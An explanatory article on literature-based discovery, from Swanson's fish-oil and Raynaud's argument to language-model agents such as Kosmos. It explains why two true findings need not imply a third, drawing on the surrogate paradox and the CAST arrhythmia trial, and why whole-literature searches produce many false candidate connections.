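# Checking AI Claims of Hidden Connections Between Separate Medical Studies

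## How a machine proposes a connection that no paper states

Literature-based discovery is a research field that searches published papers for connections that none of them states. It exists because scientists specialise, so one group studies a food or a drug, another studies a disease, and the two read different journals. If the first group finds that the drug changes something in the body, and the second finds that the same thing goes wrong in the disease, the drug might help the patients, and quite possibly nobody has noticed. Computer programs have looked for such cases since the 1990s. AI agents built on language models (programs that choose their own next step, such as which paper to read or what code to run) now do this on a far larger scale, and they return a written argument, whereas the older programs returned a list of words.

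The field began with Don Swanson, who published his first such connection in 1986. Bekhuis (2006) points out in *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* that Swanson was a mathematician and information scientist, not a physician. He ran no experiments and worked from the titles of medical papers, mostly by hand.

### Swanson's argument about fish oil

In Raynaud's syndrome, the small blood vessels of the fingers and toes narrow sharply in the cold, and the skin turns pale and numb. Swanson noticed that people with Raynaud's tend to have high blood viscosity (thick blood that flows poorly) and high platelet aggregation (the cell fragments that start a clot stick together too readily). He read elsewhere that fish oil contains a fatty acid, EPA, which lowers both, so fish oil might help people with Raynaud's. He had put together 25 articles about fish oil and the blood and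 34 about the blood and Raynaud's. *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow* (Thilakaratne, Falkner and Atapattu, 2019) reports that articles in one set did not mention or cite articles in the other, and that no third paper cited the two together, which made the case famous. Swanson called this kind of connection undiscovered public knowledge.

This argument follows a general form called the ABC model. Here, A is fish oil, B is blood viscosity and C is Raynaud's syndrome. Some papers link A to B and others link B to C, so A may be linked to C. The two published links are the premises. B, the concept that both sets of papers share, is the linking term, and the possible link between A and C is the proposed connection.

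The premises are different kinds of finding. One is an effect of fish oil, which lowers blood viscosity, and the other is an observation that viscosity is high in patients with Raynaud's. Together they show only that fish oil moves a measurement in the opposite direction from the disease. To infer a treatment, one must also assume that thick blood helps to bring on the attacks, so that thinning it would prevent some of them. Swanson's 34 articles dealt with how such changes in the blood might ease the disease, which makes his argument much stronger than a match between two words.

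In a letter to a journal, *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*, Swanson (1989) stated his hypothesis cautiously, saying that dietary fish oil "might benefit Raynaud patients". He wrote that nobody had proposed it before, which others have disputed. Doctors later tried fish oil in patients.

### Open and closed discovery

A search can begin with one end of the chain or with both. In open discovery, the user supplies only A. The program collects the terms that papers link to A, then the terms that other papers link to those, and removes any that already appear in print together with A. The remaining terms are candidates for C. A drug company looking for a new use for an old drug would search this way. One early group, led by Marc Weeber, looked for new uses of thalidomide and found support in the literature for four, including chronic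 hepatitis C and acute pancreatitis. A is whatever the user starts from, so it can also be a disease.

Closed discovery suits someone who already suspects a connection. The user supplies both A and C, and the program looks for terms that link them. Writers in the field often call this testing a hypothesis, which can mislead because nothing has yet been tried in patients or animals. Bekhuis explains that "testing" here means finding evidence in the literature that supports the hypothesis.

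Of the two, open discovery is much harder because there are so many candidates. In *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships*, a program started from Raynaud's and ranked every candidate by the number of terms it shared with the disease. Fish oil came 1,025th. In the same kind of ranking for migraine, magnesium, which Swanson had proposed in his second well-known case, came 166th. A statistical measure of how strongly terms go together did worse, ranking fish oil 1,512th and magnesium 458th. According to the paper, Swanson had not used open discovery in these cases, so the program was not failing to repeat something he had done. Still, a researcher who began with Raynaud's and read down the first list would have had to consider more than a thousand other ideas before reaching fish oil, the idea that founded the field.

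### From shared title words to agents

Swanson later worked with Neil Smalheiser of the University of Illinois at Chicago to automate part of his method in a program called Arrowsmith. The user runs two searches of PubMed, the main public index of medical papers, one for A and one for C. Arrowsmith finds the words and phrases that occur in titles from both searches, ranks them by how likely they are to make a meaningful link, and shows the two sets of titles side by side. A person reads the titles and decides whether there is an argument to be made. A second mode takes a single topic and ranks other bodies of literature by how many terms they share with it.

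Two sets of medical papers will share words like "treatment" and "patient" whatever they are about, so Swanson and Smalheiser gave the program filters. One was a list of words to ignore, which people compiled by hand and which had grown to nearly 9,500 entries by 2006. Another was a cut-off based on how frequent a term is. There was also an option to admit only terms of a certain category, such as dietary factors or toxins.

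The evidence is mixed on how much of each paper a program should use. Thilakaratne and colleagues cite one study in which titles alone gave better results than abstracts, and another in which full text gave better results than titles and abstracts. Longer text contains more true links but also more noise.

Other programs count co-occurrences, where two terms appear in the same title, abstract or paper. BITOLA, a program from Ljubljana, does this with the subject headings that trained indexers at the US National Library of Medicine assign to each paper, and adds background knowledge about genes. Subject headings are tidier than raw words because an indexer has already decided what the paper is about. But co-occurrence ignores what the paper found, so a paper reporting that fish oil has no effect on viscosity counts as a link between the two, just as a paper reporting that fish oil lowers viscosity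 does.

Some programs extract relations made up of a subject, a verb and an object, such as "fish oil lowers viscosity". They can then distinguish a drug that lowers something from one that raises it, and look for a drug whose effect opposes that of the disease. An OECD essay by Smalheiser, Hahn-Powell and colleagues describes two such systems. SemBT combines extracted relations with measurements of gene activity. Influence Search weights each relation by how often papers discuss it and how much their authors hedge, so "may reduce" counts for less than "reduces".

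The field produced little for most of its history. Smalheiser and colleagues count roughly 25 specific hypotheses from its main groups and a few others, some of which have passed experimental tests. They concede that few biomedical researchers use the tools, which take training and are mostly presented at computing conferences. *EpiphaNet*, which introduced another tool, found very few studies of working scientists using any of them.

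Language-model agents have increased the scale of this work. Kosmos, from the San Francisco company Edison Scientific, is a well-documented example. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) describe how a run works. A scientist supplies a dataset and a broad objective, then leaves the system alone for up to 12 hours. Kosmos works in cycles, each with up to ten tasks for agents that either search and read the literature or write and run code on the data. Summaries of their findings go into a shared record, which Kosmos uses to choose the next round of tasks. On average, Kosmos reads 1,500 papers and executes 42,000 lines of code per run. At the end, it writes three or four reports in which every statement cites either a paper or a piece of analysis.

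Other systems are organised differently. Stanford's *The Virtual Biotech* has a coordinating agent, called the Chief Scientific Officer, that assigns work to specialist agents, while a reviewer agent criticises their methods and sends the work back when the evidence is incomplete. *An open agentic AI co-scientist for clinical and biomedical discovery* (Roberts, Abrams and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source agent that takes a scientist's question, researches the literature, forms hypotheses and runs the analyses. Biomni, from another Stanford-led team, is free, and its developers say it can turn a plain-language request into a whole research workflow (Xin, *Meet Biomni*, 2026). In October 2026, OpenAI's *Using thousands of AI agents to uncover new leads in biological data* described agents working in parallel on data from millions of brain cells. Much of this goes beyond literature-based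 discovery in Swanson's sense, because one premise may now come from a paper and the other from an analysis the agent has just run.

Arrowsmith displayed the linking terms and left readers to work out the argument. An agent writes out the argument in fluent prose, so anyone checking it has to identify the premises. Citations help with this and can support individual premises, but they cannot support the proposed connection itself, because a connection already stated in a paper would not be a discovery.

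### What "holding up" can mean

Smalheiser, who has worked on the ABC model for as long as almost anyone, thinks other patterns are worth searching for too. He and his colleagues describe chains with several linking terms, searches for pairs of topics that a field studies often but never together, and ways of adding up weak evidence, such as similar case reports published independently by several doctors. They also note that if A affects B and B affects C, "A affects C" is a natural hypothesis, but the literature contains a vast number of these. Researchers have to find the few that are new, plausible and interesting enough for a scientist to study, and those hypotheses still need to be tested.

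So how often do the proposals hold up? The question has no single answer, partly because people use the phrase for four different things.

A claim may hold up in the sense that the cited papers report what the argument takes from them. This is a weaker standard than it sounds, yet human authors sometimes fail to meet it too. Swanson wrote that fish oil might benefit Raynaud's patients, but three decades later Thilakaratne and colleagues summarised his hypothesis as "Raynaud can be cured using fish oil".

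A claim is new if no earlier publication states it, true if A really does affect C in the body, and useful if patients do better when somebody acts on it. A true claim can easily be useless if the effect is tiny or the dose is toxic. The further a proposal is from what people already know, the more interesting it is and, other things being equal, the less likely it is to be true. Smalheiser and colleagues give the example of dexamethasone, a steroid that helps patients with COVID-19. Similar steroids are quite likely to help too, but nobody would be surprised if they did.

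In one run, Mitchener and colleagues gave Kosmos chemical measurements from the brains of 17 mice, some of which had entered a protective, cooled state. Kosmos concluded that the cooled brains were recycling nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA, rather than making more from scratch. The recycling finding matched what the human team behind the experiment had found, with nearly identical effect sizes. It was therefore not new to them, though they had not yet published it. The match is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because two analyses of the same 17 mice can share a mistake. Mitchener and colleagues accept that the data could not settle whether the brains were making nucleotides from scratch, because the measurements showed how much of each chemical was present, not how fast the brain produced it. None of this yet shows how to treat a person with a brain injury.

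Laboratories have confirmed some of these systems' proposals. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, says that several systems have produced such findings, but calls the path from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis "still often anecdotal". A handful of confirmed cases does not give a success rate, because calculating one also requires knowing how many proposals failed and how many nobody tested.

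The overseer is the person or body that decides what to do with each proposal, and which sense of holding up matters most depends on who the overseer is. The head of a laboratory, choosing which of forty suggestions deserves six months of a technician's time, wants to know whether the premises are sound and whether another group has already done the work. A funder faces the same choice with more money at stake. An ethics board has to judge whether the evidence justifies giving a drug to volunteers, and a regulator has to judge whether the drug's benefits to patients outweigh its risks. A doctor whose patient asks about fish oil doesn't need to know whether the idea was new in 1986.

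Doctors also meet these proposals earlier, when they evaluate a machine's suggestions. Smalheiser and colleagues discuss a 2021 project that used neural networks to propose existing drugs for COVID-19. They note that the doctor evaluating the list may sometimes find it hard to see why a drug is on it. They recommend running a closed search between the drug and the disease, so that the doctor has a chain of published findings to read and can disagree with it.

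## Why two true findings need not add up to a third

A doctor may look up every citation behind a proposed connection and find that each paper reports what the AI took from it. Some published findings are wrong, but the ABC model can lead to a false connection even when every finding is correct, because a link from A to B and a link from B to C do not guarantee a link from A to C.

### Correlations do not chain

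The simplest kind of link is a correlation. It runs from −1, where one quantity falls in exact step as another rises, through 0, where the two have no straight-line relation, to 1, where they rise in exact step. Anyone who knows r(AB), the correlation of A with B, and r(BC), the correlation of B with C, can work out the limits within which r(AC) must lie:

r(AC) = r(AB) × r(BC) ± √[(1 − r(AB)²) × (1 − r(BC)²)]

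The minus sign gives the lower limit and the plus sign gives the upper. If r(AB) and r(BC) are both 0.5, the product is 0.25 and the square root is 0.75, so r(AC) can be anything from −0.5 to 1. A and C could be perfectly correlated, uncorrelated, or negatively correlated.

These limits come from geometry. A correlation is the cosine of the angle between two arrows that represent the variables, and *Nearly parallel is nearly transitive* (2019) gives the rule from spherical trigonometry that relates three such angles. A correlation of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees. If A and C are each 60 degrees from B, they may point the same way, or they may lie on opposite sides of B, 120 degrees apart, with a correlation of −0.5. A and C are certain to be positively correlated only if their angles from B add up to less than 90 degrees. R-bloggers' *Correlation is not transitive, in general at least* gives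 the equivalent condition that the squares of their correlations with B must sum to more than 1.

Two equal premises would therefore each have to exceed about 0.71. Safer and Watson (2008), in *Using Correlation in Studies of Studies*, asked what would guarantee a chosen strength of link between variables from different studies. By the formula above, guaranteeing an r(AC) of at least 0.5 requires two premises of about 0.87. Links between a blood measurement and a disease are rarely that strong. With two premises of 0.3, r(AC) can lie anywhere between −0.82 and 1.

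A Good Morning America column gives a real example from baseball. Among New York Yankees with more than 300 at-bats in the previous year, players who hit more triples had more hits overall, and players with more hits had more home runs. Yet the players who hit more triples tended to hit fewer home runs. Presumably triples require speed and home runs require strength, and both count as hits.

Two positive correlations are still some evidence for a third. *When is correlation transitive?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that correlations carry over on average, even though this isn't guaranteed in any single case. For someone who knows nothing else about the three quantities, the best guess for r(AC) is the product of r(AB) and r(BC), so 0.25 when both are 0.5. This guess is positive but weaker than either known correlation. It also assumes that both correlations describe the same population,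 and in literature-based discovery they usually come from different ones.

### How a chain of causes can break

Significance's *Correlation and causation explained* suggests that people who expect correlations to chain are thinking about causes. If A raises B and B raises C, it seems obvious that A raises C. But many ABC arguments, including Swanson's about fish oil, have a cause in one premise and only a correlation in the other. B and C can be correlated even if changing B has no effect on C.

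B and C may share a confounder, a third factor that influences both and so makes them vary together without either causing the other. For example, a soap might remove tobacco stains from the fingers, and people with stained fingers get lung cancer more often. But smoking causes both the stains and the cancer, and the stains do not cause the cancer, so removing them with the soap does not prevent lung cancer.

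A confounder can even reverse a link. *Qualitative evaluation of associations by the transitivity of the association signs* (Jiang, Ding and Geng, 2014) reproduces figures on women's smoking and survival. Overall, 24 percent of the smokers had died, compared with 31 percent of the non-smokers, which made smoking look protective. But within each of the four age groups, the smokers were more likely to have died. Age was the confounder, since 26 percent of the non-smokers were 65 or over, compared with 8 percent of the smokers.

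C may also be a cause of B rather than its effect. Infections cause fever and aspirin lowers fever, but aspirin does not cure the infection. The drug and the disease both affect B, but neither affects the other. A reader commenting on *When is correlation transitive* states the general rule that correlation does not carry over from A to C when both cause B, though it often does when B lies on the causal path between them or causes both.

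Even if B does cause C, A may also affect C other than through B. Jiang and colleagues give a table of numbers for this case, presented here as an imaginary drug trial. The drug (A) raises the share of patients with a good marker (B) from 40 to 60 percent. Of the patients with a good marker, 54 percent recover (C), compared with 46 percent of the rest. But 46 percent of treated patients recover, compared with 54 percent of untreated patients.

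In both the treated and untreated groups, patients with a good marker have a recovery rate 10 percentage points higher than the rest. The drug gives a good marker to an extra 20 percent of patients, which adds 2 points to the overall recovery rate. But the drug also directly lowers the chance of recovery by 10 points, whatever a patient's marker, so its net effect is to lower the recovery rate by 8 points.

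Because the body regulates itself, it often produces a second route that counteracts the first. Halpern's *Sufficient Conditions for Causality to be Transitive* gives the example of body temperature. Hot weather briefly warms the body's core, which triggers sweating and other responses that bring the core back to normal. Each step causes the next, but nobody would say that the hot weather caused the normal temperature. Similarly, a drug that lowers a hormone may prompt the body to make more of it, and a study that measured the hormone an hour after the dose would miss this.

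An argument can fail even with one route, no confounder and every arrow pointing the right way. In another of Jiang and colleagues' examples, B has three levels, which we can picture as low, medium and high amounts of a protective protein. Without the drug, 60 percent of patients have a low level and 40 percent have a high one. The drug moves everyone to medium, which raises the average. But the chance of recovery is 10 percent at the low and medium levels and 90 percent at the high level, so the drug lowers the recovery rate from 42 percent to 10 percent. The premises "the drug raises the protein" and "patients with more of the protein do better" are both true, and a program would extract them from the two abstracts.

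### Why separate studies make the fault harder to see

The smoking figures came from one set of records that held each woman's age, smoking and survival, so anyone could split the women by age and see the link reverse. Literature-based discovery, by contrast, looks for pairs that nobody has studied together. One team gives people fish oil and measures their blood, while another measures the blood of people with Raynaud's. Each team can adjust for confounders of its own link if it recorded them. But nobody can check whether, among patients with equally thick blood, those taking fish oil have fewer attacks, because nobody measured fish oil intake, blood thickness and attacks in the same people.

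*Harnessing naturally randomized transcription to infer regulatory relationships among genes* presents a theorem about a genetic variant, which individuals inherit more or less at random, and the activity of two genes. Three conditions together are enough to establish that the variant acts on the first gene, that the first gene acts on the second, and that no hidden factor drives both genes. The variant must affect the first gene, it must affect the second, and it must make no further difference to the second among individuals with the same activity in the first. An ABC argument can meet the first condition, but it includes no data on the other two.

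A randomised trial of A does not remove the difficulty either. Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues (2023) point out in *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* that a trial randomises the treatment but not the marker, so some other feature of the patients can still influence both the marker and the outcome. Patient records and genetic databases sometimes supply the missing joint measurements, and an agent such as Kosmos could run the comparison itself if its dataset included A, B and C.

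### The surrogate paradox and the CAST trial

A surrogate marker is a measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about. Trials use markers because they can be observed sooner. A cancer trial may measure tumour growth instead of deaths, and an AIDS trial may count certain immune cells instead of deaths. An ABC argument that links a drug to a disease through a measurement also uses that measurement as a stand-in for the disease.

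Statisticians call it the surrogate paradox when a drug improves a marker, a better marker goes with a better outcome, and yet the drug makes the outcome worse. Confounding and a harmful second route can both contribute to it. Shafie Khorassani and colleagues add a third explanation, in which the drug changes the marker in some patients while the marker affects the outcome in others. Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure by 20 points in half the patients, whose pressure was not harming them, and raises it by 5 in the other half, whose pressure was harming them. Average pressure falls by 7.5 points, but the only patients whose health changes get worse. For this reason, according to *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016), the paradox can occur even when the drug improves the marker on average and improving the marker causes a better outcome on average.

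The best-known case involves drugs for irregular heartbeats. Some heart attack survivors have frequent extra beats that start in the heart's lower chambers, and these survivors are more likely to die suddenly. Several drugs suppress the beats. Here the drug is A, the extra beats are B and sudden death is C. Both premises were true, and it seemed to follow that the drugs would save lives. According to Shafie Khorassani and colleagues, regulators had approved a drug on this reasoning before anyone knew how it affected mortality.

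The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST, tested the conclusion. Its investigators recruited people who had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier, had at least six extra beats an hour, and felt few or no symptoms. According to the *Preliminary report* (1989), each patient first tried one or more of three drugs (encainide, flecainide and moricizine) while a portable monitor recorded the heartbeat. By the end of March 1989, 2,309 people had entered this phase. A drug suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them, and the investigators randomly assigned only these patients to stay on the drug or switch to a placebo.

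After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of 725 on placebo, and the investigators stopped that part of the trial. NEJM Journal Watch reports a final count of 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. That is roughly one extra death for every 21 people treated. Abnormal heart rhythm, which the drugs were meant to prevent, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo.

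The investigators continued with only moricizine in a second trial, which they also stopped early. According to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial II* (2010), more patients died on moricizine than without it in the first 14 days. In the longer phase, 49 patients on the drug died or had a cardiac arrest because of their heart rhythm, compared with 42 on placebo, a difference that chance could easily explain.

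CAST is an unusually clear example because of the trial phase before randomisation. The drug had already suppressed the extra beats in every patient who went on to receive it or a placebo, so the first premise held for each of them. If the beats had merely been a sign of a damaged heart, with the damage as a confounder, suppressing them would have been useless and the death rates would have matched. The extra deaths mean that the drugs also did harm by some other route. The trial did not establish that route, but a recent review, *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (Karakasis, Grigoriou and colleagues, 2026), gives a likely one. Flecainide slows the electrical signal that makes the heart contract. In muscle that is short of blood, the signal slows unevenly and can loop back, setting off a dangerous rhythm.

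### When the two studies are about different things

Even a sound causal chain needs both premises to apply to the same species, but one may come from mice and the other from people. Jiang and colleagues cite two randomised trials of an anthrax vaccine, one in human volunteers and one in macaques. No ethical trial could expose the volunteers to a lethal dose of anthrax, so only the macaque trial could measure survival. The conclusion that the vaccine would save people therefore assumes that a response that protects macaques also protects humans. That may well be right, but neither trial tests it.

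Dose raises the same problem. A compound may lower B in a dish at a concentration that no patient could tolerate, while the papers linking B to C describe much smaller differences in B between ordinary people. The same tablet can also produce different drug levels in different patients. Karakasis and colleagues note that flecainide has a narrow margin between a useful and a toxic level and can build up in patients whose kidneys or liver clear it slowly.

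Studies also differ in the patients they enroll, and the aftermath of CAST shows that this can mislead doctors in either direction. About four in five CAST patients had entered within 30 days of a heart attack, and most had weakened hearts. Doctors then avoided flecainide in many other kinds of heart disease, which Karakasis and colleagues consider the same sort of error as the original one. They cite a study of patients with stable coronary disease and atrial fibrillation, a different rhythm disorder, in which 9.1 percent of those on flecainide died within three years, compared with 19.3 percent of those on another class of drug. The researchers matched the groups, but doctors had chosen who received which drug, so the flecainide patients may still have been healthier to begin with. In another study, patients with obstructed coronary arteries fared worse on flecainide's class of drugs than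 on an alternative. Karakasis and colleagues want new trials before practice changes.

Statisticians have no full remedy for this problem. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate, from one trial, how well a marker would perform in a new group of patients with a different mix of, say, ages and medical histories. The method assumes that patients with the same recorded characteristics would respond alike in both groups. It also needs a trial that measured both the marker and the outcome, which an ABC argument does not have.

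The linking term can mean different things in the two sets of papers. "Inflammation" may mean swelling in a joint in one paper and a slow process in the wall of an artery in another. "Viscosity" may refer to whole blood or only to plasma, the liquid part. Programs that match words or subject headings will readily link such papers, and a language model can write a fluent paragraph connecting them without mentioning the difference.

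Some systems link terms that are related but not identical. *Ontology-based inference for causal explanation* (2010) allows this when the first term is a kind of the second. If a drug causes drowsiness and any impairment of attention causes accidents, then the drug causes accidents, because drowsiness is a kind of impaired attention. The inference fails when the second term is a kind of the first. For example, a drug that reduces inflammation in general may not affect the one kind that drives a particular disease.

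Halpern retells a philosophers' example in which the error is harder to spot. A man means to set off a bomb with his right hand. A dog bites that hand, so he presses the button with his left, and the bomb explodes. The bite caused the left-handed press, and the press caused the explosion, but the bite did not cause the explosion. The bite affected which hand he used, while the explosion depended only on whether he pressed the button at all. McDonnell (2018), in *Transitivity and proportionality in causation*, calls one family of such puzzles mismatch cases. A medical version would link a drug that changes a protein's form to a disease that depends on the protein's amount.

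### When the inference is sound

In many causal chains, the first event does cause the last. When a billiards player strikes one ball into another and the second drops into a pocket, everyone agrees that the player sank it. Halpern suspects that most everyday chains are like this, because people struggle to think of counterexamples even when told that some exist. This is a hunch based on introspection and on asking colleagues. Causal chains in the body may also behave differently from those in billiards, because the body corrects itself.

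He does prove that a causal chain must hold under two conditions. Here, "A causes B" means simply that B would not have happened without A. If A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C provided that every causal route from A to C passes through B, and that A can bring about every value B might take. The drug with a direct harmful effect breaks the first condition. The dog bite breaks the second, because in this story the man would have pressed the button whatever the dog did. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a chain with several routes may still hold if the effects do not cancel.

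Probabilities have a similar rule, which philosophers call screening off. B screens off A from C if, once someone knows whether B is present, learning whether A is present doesn't help them predict C. *Screening off generalized* (Atkinson and Peijnenburg, 2021) traces the idea to Hans Reichenbach and shows that the strengths of the links multiply when B screens off A from C. If A raises the chance of B by 30 percentage points and B raises the chance of C by 30, A raises the chance of C by 9. One more link of the same strength brings this below 3, so a long chain can be valid and still too weak to help a patient.

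The argument does not need full screening off. Atkinson and Peijnenburg explain that the link keeps its direction as long as A does not make C less likely, either among cases with B or among cases without it. A may also make C more likely by a second route. In their example, Queen Victoria's son Leopold had haemophilia, her daughter Alice carried the gene, and Alice's son Rupert had the disease. If we knew only that Alice was a carrier, we would estimate Rupert's chance of having the disease at a half. If we knew only that Leopold was a haemophiliac, we would estimate it slightly higher, since Alice might then have had the disease herself and been certain to pass it on.

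For drugs and markers, *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three conditions that together rule out the surrogate paradox:

- Among treated patients, those with a better marker have better outcomes, and the same is true among untreated patients.
- Whatever cut-off one picks for a good marker, at least as many treated as untreated patients reach it.
- Among patients with the same marker value, the treated do better than the untreated.

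The cut-off condition excludes the drug that moved everyone to a medium level of protein, because fewer treated patients reached the high level. The comparison at equal marker values excludes the drugs in CAST and the soap. Among people with clean fingers, the soap users include smokers who have washed the stains off, so they get more cancer than the others. But this comparison again requires data on A, B and C from the same people. Someone joining two separate literatures has to assume that the condition holds, based on what is known about the drug. According to *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (2025), even conditions confirmed in one study protect against a false conclusion in the next only if the relation between marker and outcome stays exactly the same, which is unlikely.

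Jiang and colleagues tested the inference on data where they could check the answer. Researchers had randomly assigned 1,801 unemployed people either to job-search workshops or to a booklet of tips. Jiang and colleagues split the data in two and pretended that one half recorded only who was assigned to the workshops and people's confidence in looking for work, and the other only confidence and symptoms of depression. The workshops raised confidence, and confident people had fewer symptoms, so they inferred that the workshops tended to reduce symptoms. In the full data, the workshop group did have fewer symptoms, though the difference was small enough to be chance. The test also favored the inference, because both halves came from one population and the assumption that the workshops did not worsen depression by another route came from the full data.

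Doctors and philosophers disagree about how much this counts against reasoning from mechanisms in general. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* contrasts two readings of the heart-rhythm story. Howick presents the usual one, that the story shows statistical evidence from trials is superior to reasoning from mechanisms. Holman replies that drug companies' financial interests had badly distorted the evidence, so the case is too weak a basis for ranking one kind of evidence above the other. Holman may be right about the history, but the inference would have been unsafe even without a sponsor, because nobody had checked whether the drugs affected survival in some other way.

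Mechanistic reasoning is strongest when there is little room for the treatment to affect the outcome in another way. For example, people with type 1 diabetes make almost no insulin, and injections replace it. Swanson's argument was less secure. His two linking terms, blood viscosity and platelet aggregation, pointed towards benefit, but the articles he connected could not show whether fish oil also affected blood vessels in a way that would cause more Raynaud's attacks.

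## How many false connections to expect from a search of the whole literature

Swanson chose fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome himself, so his readers had one argument to examine. A program that searches every medical abstract for pairs of terms with something in common can propose billions of connections, and nearly all of them will be false, trivial or already known to specialists. How far we can trust its results depends partly on the number of candidates.

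### Almost everything is two steps from everything else

In *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships*, Jonathan Wren of the University of Oklahoma built a network from 12.9 million records dated up to May 2003 in MEDLINE, the main database within PubMed. The network contained 112,805 objects, such as genes, diseases, drugs and chemicals. Wren linked two objects whenever they appeared in the same title or abstract, which gave 10,873,926 links. Each link joins two objects, so the average object had about 193 links.

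That many objects can form 6.4 billion pairs, and fewer than one pair in 500 had a link. Most of the unlinked pairs share a linking term, so any of those could be an undiscovered connection. Shared terms are this common because links are very uneven, with most objects having few and a handful having enormous numbers. If every object had exactly 193 links, two steps from a starting point would reach at most about 37,000 objects, or a third of the network. But "blood" alone appeared in 17.5 percent of the records. Papers on even an obscure disease will almost certainly mention blood or something equally common, and a second step from there reaches nearly every object. Wren concludes that any starting term has an indirect connection to most of the network. A shared linking term is therefore very weak evidence of a real connection, because most unrelated pairs have one too.

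The numbers grow further with a larger vocabulary. Preiss, Stevenson and Gaizauskas (2015), in *Exploring relation types for literature-based discovery*, ran an open search on abstracts from 2000 to 2005, after removing 924 very common terms and 70 whole categories of term, such as geographic areas and languages. Linking terms that appeared in the same abstract still produced 14.6 billion candidate pairs. Requiring both terms to appear in the same sentence reduced this to 5.7 billion, and requiring the same title reduced it to 787 million. By their most generous count, about one in 19,000 of the abstract-based pairs appeared as a stated relation in papers from the next five years. This figure is only a rough guide to how rare true connections are, because nobody has investigated most of the pairs.

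The linking terms can be absurd. When Preiss and colleagues looked for what joined Raynaud's to fish oil, the program at first returned "patient" and "volunteer helper". A later paper, *Quantifying and filtering knowledge generated by literature based discovery* (Preiss and Stevenson, 2017), reported "operating theatre" and "set of teeth". So a program can list a good idea without a good reason for it, and anyone who only counts how many famous discoveries it repeats will still credit it with finding the link between Raynaud's and fish oil.

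Filters reduce the number of candidate connections, but they can also remove real ones. The medical thesaurus behind both studies has separate entries for Raynaud disease and Raynaud phenomenon, so a paper about one didn't count towards the other. Once Preiss and colleagues had merged such synonyms, blood viscosity appeared among the linking terms. Merging synonyms and dropping the unhelpful categories also cut the candidates from the 1960–1985 literature from 1.78 billion to 224 million. But most of the filters that Preiss and Stevenson tried lost the fish oil connection, partly because the software had never extracted the sentences that the connection depends on. They could recover it by allowing two linking terms in a row, and a few of the resulting chains ran through blood viscosity. With synonyms merged, there were 1,333 chains with two linking terms between fish oil and Raynaud's alone.

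### Scoring candidates against chance

Since nearly every pair shares something, Wren tried to measure how informative the shared terms are. He began with mutual information, a standard measure of how much the presence of one term reveals about the presence of another. In his version, the score for two terms that appear together is

score(A, B) = P(A and B) / [P(A) × P(B)]

where P is the share of records that mention a term or both terms. If A and B each appear in 10 percent of records and have nothing to do with each other, they should appear together in 1 percent, and the score is 1. If they appear together in 3 percent, the score is 3. The usual formula takes the logarithm of this ratio. Wren left the logarithm out so that an uninformative link would add little to a total instead of counting against it. He also started counting only when a term first appeared in print, so that a gene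 discovered in 1995 would not lose points for its absence from papers of the 1970s.

A and C never appear together, so this formula cannot score them directly. For each linking term, Wren took the lower of its two scores, on the principle that a chain is no stronger than its weakest link, and then averaged the results over all the linking terms:

score(A, C) = average over every B of min[score(A, B), score(B, C)]

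He tested this on pairs that already had a direct link, checking how quickly each ranking method recovered the most informative of them. Across 50 randomly chosen objects, the weakest-link score averaged 43 percent on his measure, against 9 percent for counting shared terms. This is good evidence that the indirect score predicts the direct one. But the direct score only measures which words authors use together, so the result is no evidence that either score tracks what happens in the body.

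Scores also have to be compared with what chance would produce. Wren took 10,000 dictionary words, none very common or very rare, and built a second network from their appearances in 100,000 titles and abstracts. Shared links between words like these should mostly be accidental. If words occurred independently of each other, the average score would be 1. For pairs of words with between 500 and 1,000 shared links, the average was about 0.7, because words in real text don't occur independently.

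When two words had fewer links in common, their average score was higher and the scores varied more. This is a problem for literature-based discovery because a connection that everyone has missed will often have only a few linking terms, which is when chance most easily produces a high score. Long lists of candidates also produce more false connections. If chance alone beats a cut-off once in a thousand tries, about 110 worthless candidates will beat it in a list of 112,000, which is the length of the list for a single starting term. Dictionary words are also a lenient comparison, because random words don't reproduce the overlap between two diseases that share hundreds of linking terms because the same specialists study both with the same blood tests.

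Swanson's fish oil and magnesium discoveries ranked even lower by mutual information than by a count of shared terms, which had placed fish oil 1,025th for Raynaud's. The test should have been easy, since the records ran to 2003 and so included Swanson's own papers. However, Wren found only five papers that mentioned both Raynaud's and fish oil or its fatty acids, and three of them were about text mining. If the list for Raynaud's held most of the network, 1,025th place is somewhere in the top 2 percent. That is an achievement for a formula that uses no medical knowledge, but it is no use to a laboratory that can follow up only five ideas a year.

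The top-ranked candidates were relevant but hardly new. For migraine, they included nausea, vomiting, dizziness and sumatriptan, a drug that doctors already prescribe for it. Wren had left known links in his lists, but the problem persists when a program removes them. Preiss (2019), in *Is automatic detection of hidden knowledge an anomaly?*, observes that a large share of machine-generated connections are valid and generally known, even though no single paper states them. *Avoiding background knowledge* proposes using machine learning to identify what is new in each article and searching only that. A count of true candidates will therefore overstate how many are worth having, because some are too obvious to be useful.

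Newer methods represent each word as a list of numbers and compare the lists. The essay *How Much New Knowledge is Hidden in Scientific Text?* argues that a popular method of this kind still approximates mutual information, and suggests that language models probably face the same limit. That seems doubtful for a model that can follow what a sentence asserts, and the limit does not apply to an agent such as Kosmos that also analyses data. But such an agent still has to choose among the same enormous number of candidates.

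### When the premises are wrong

So far the links themselves have counted as correct. A program may misread a paper, however, and a paper may be wrong.

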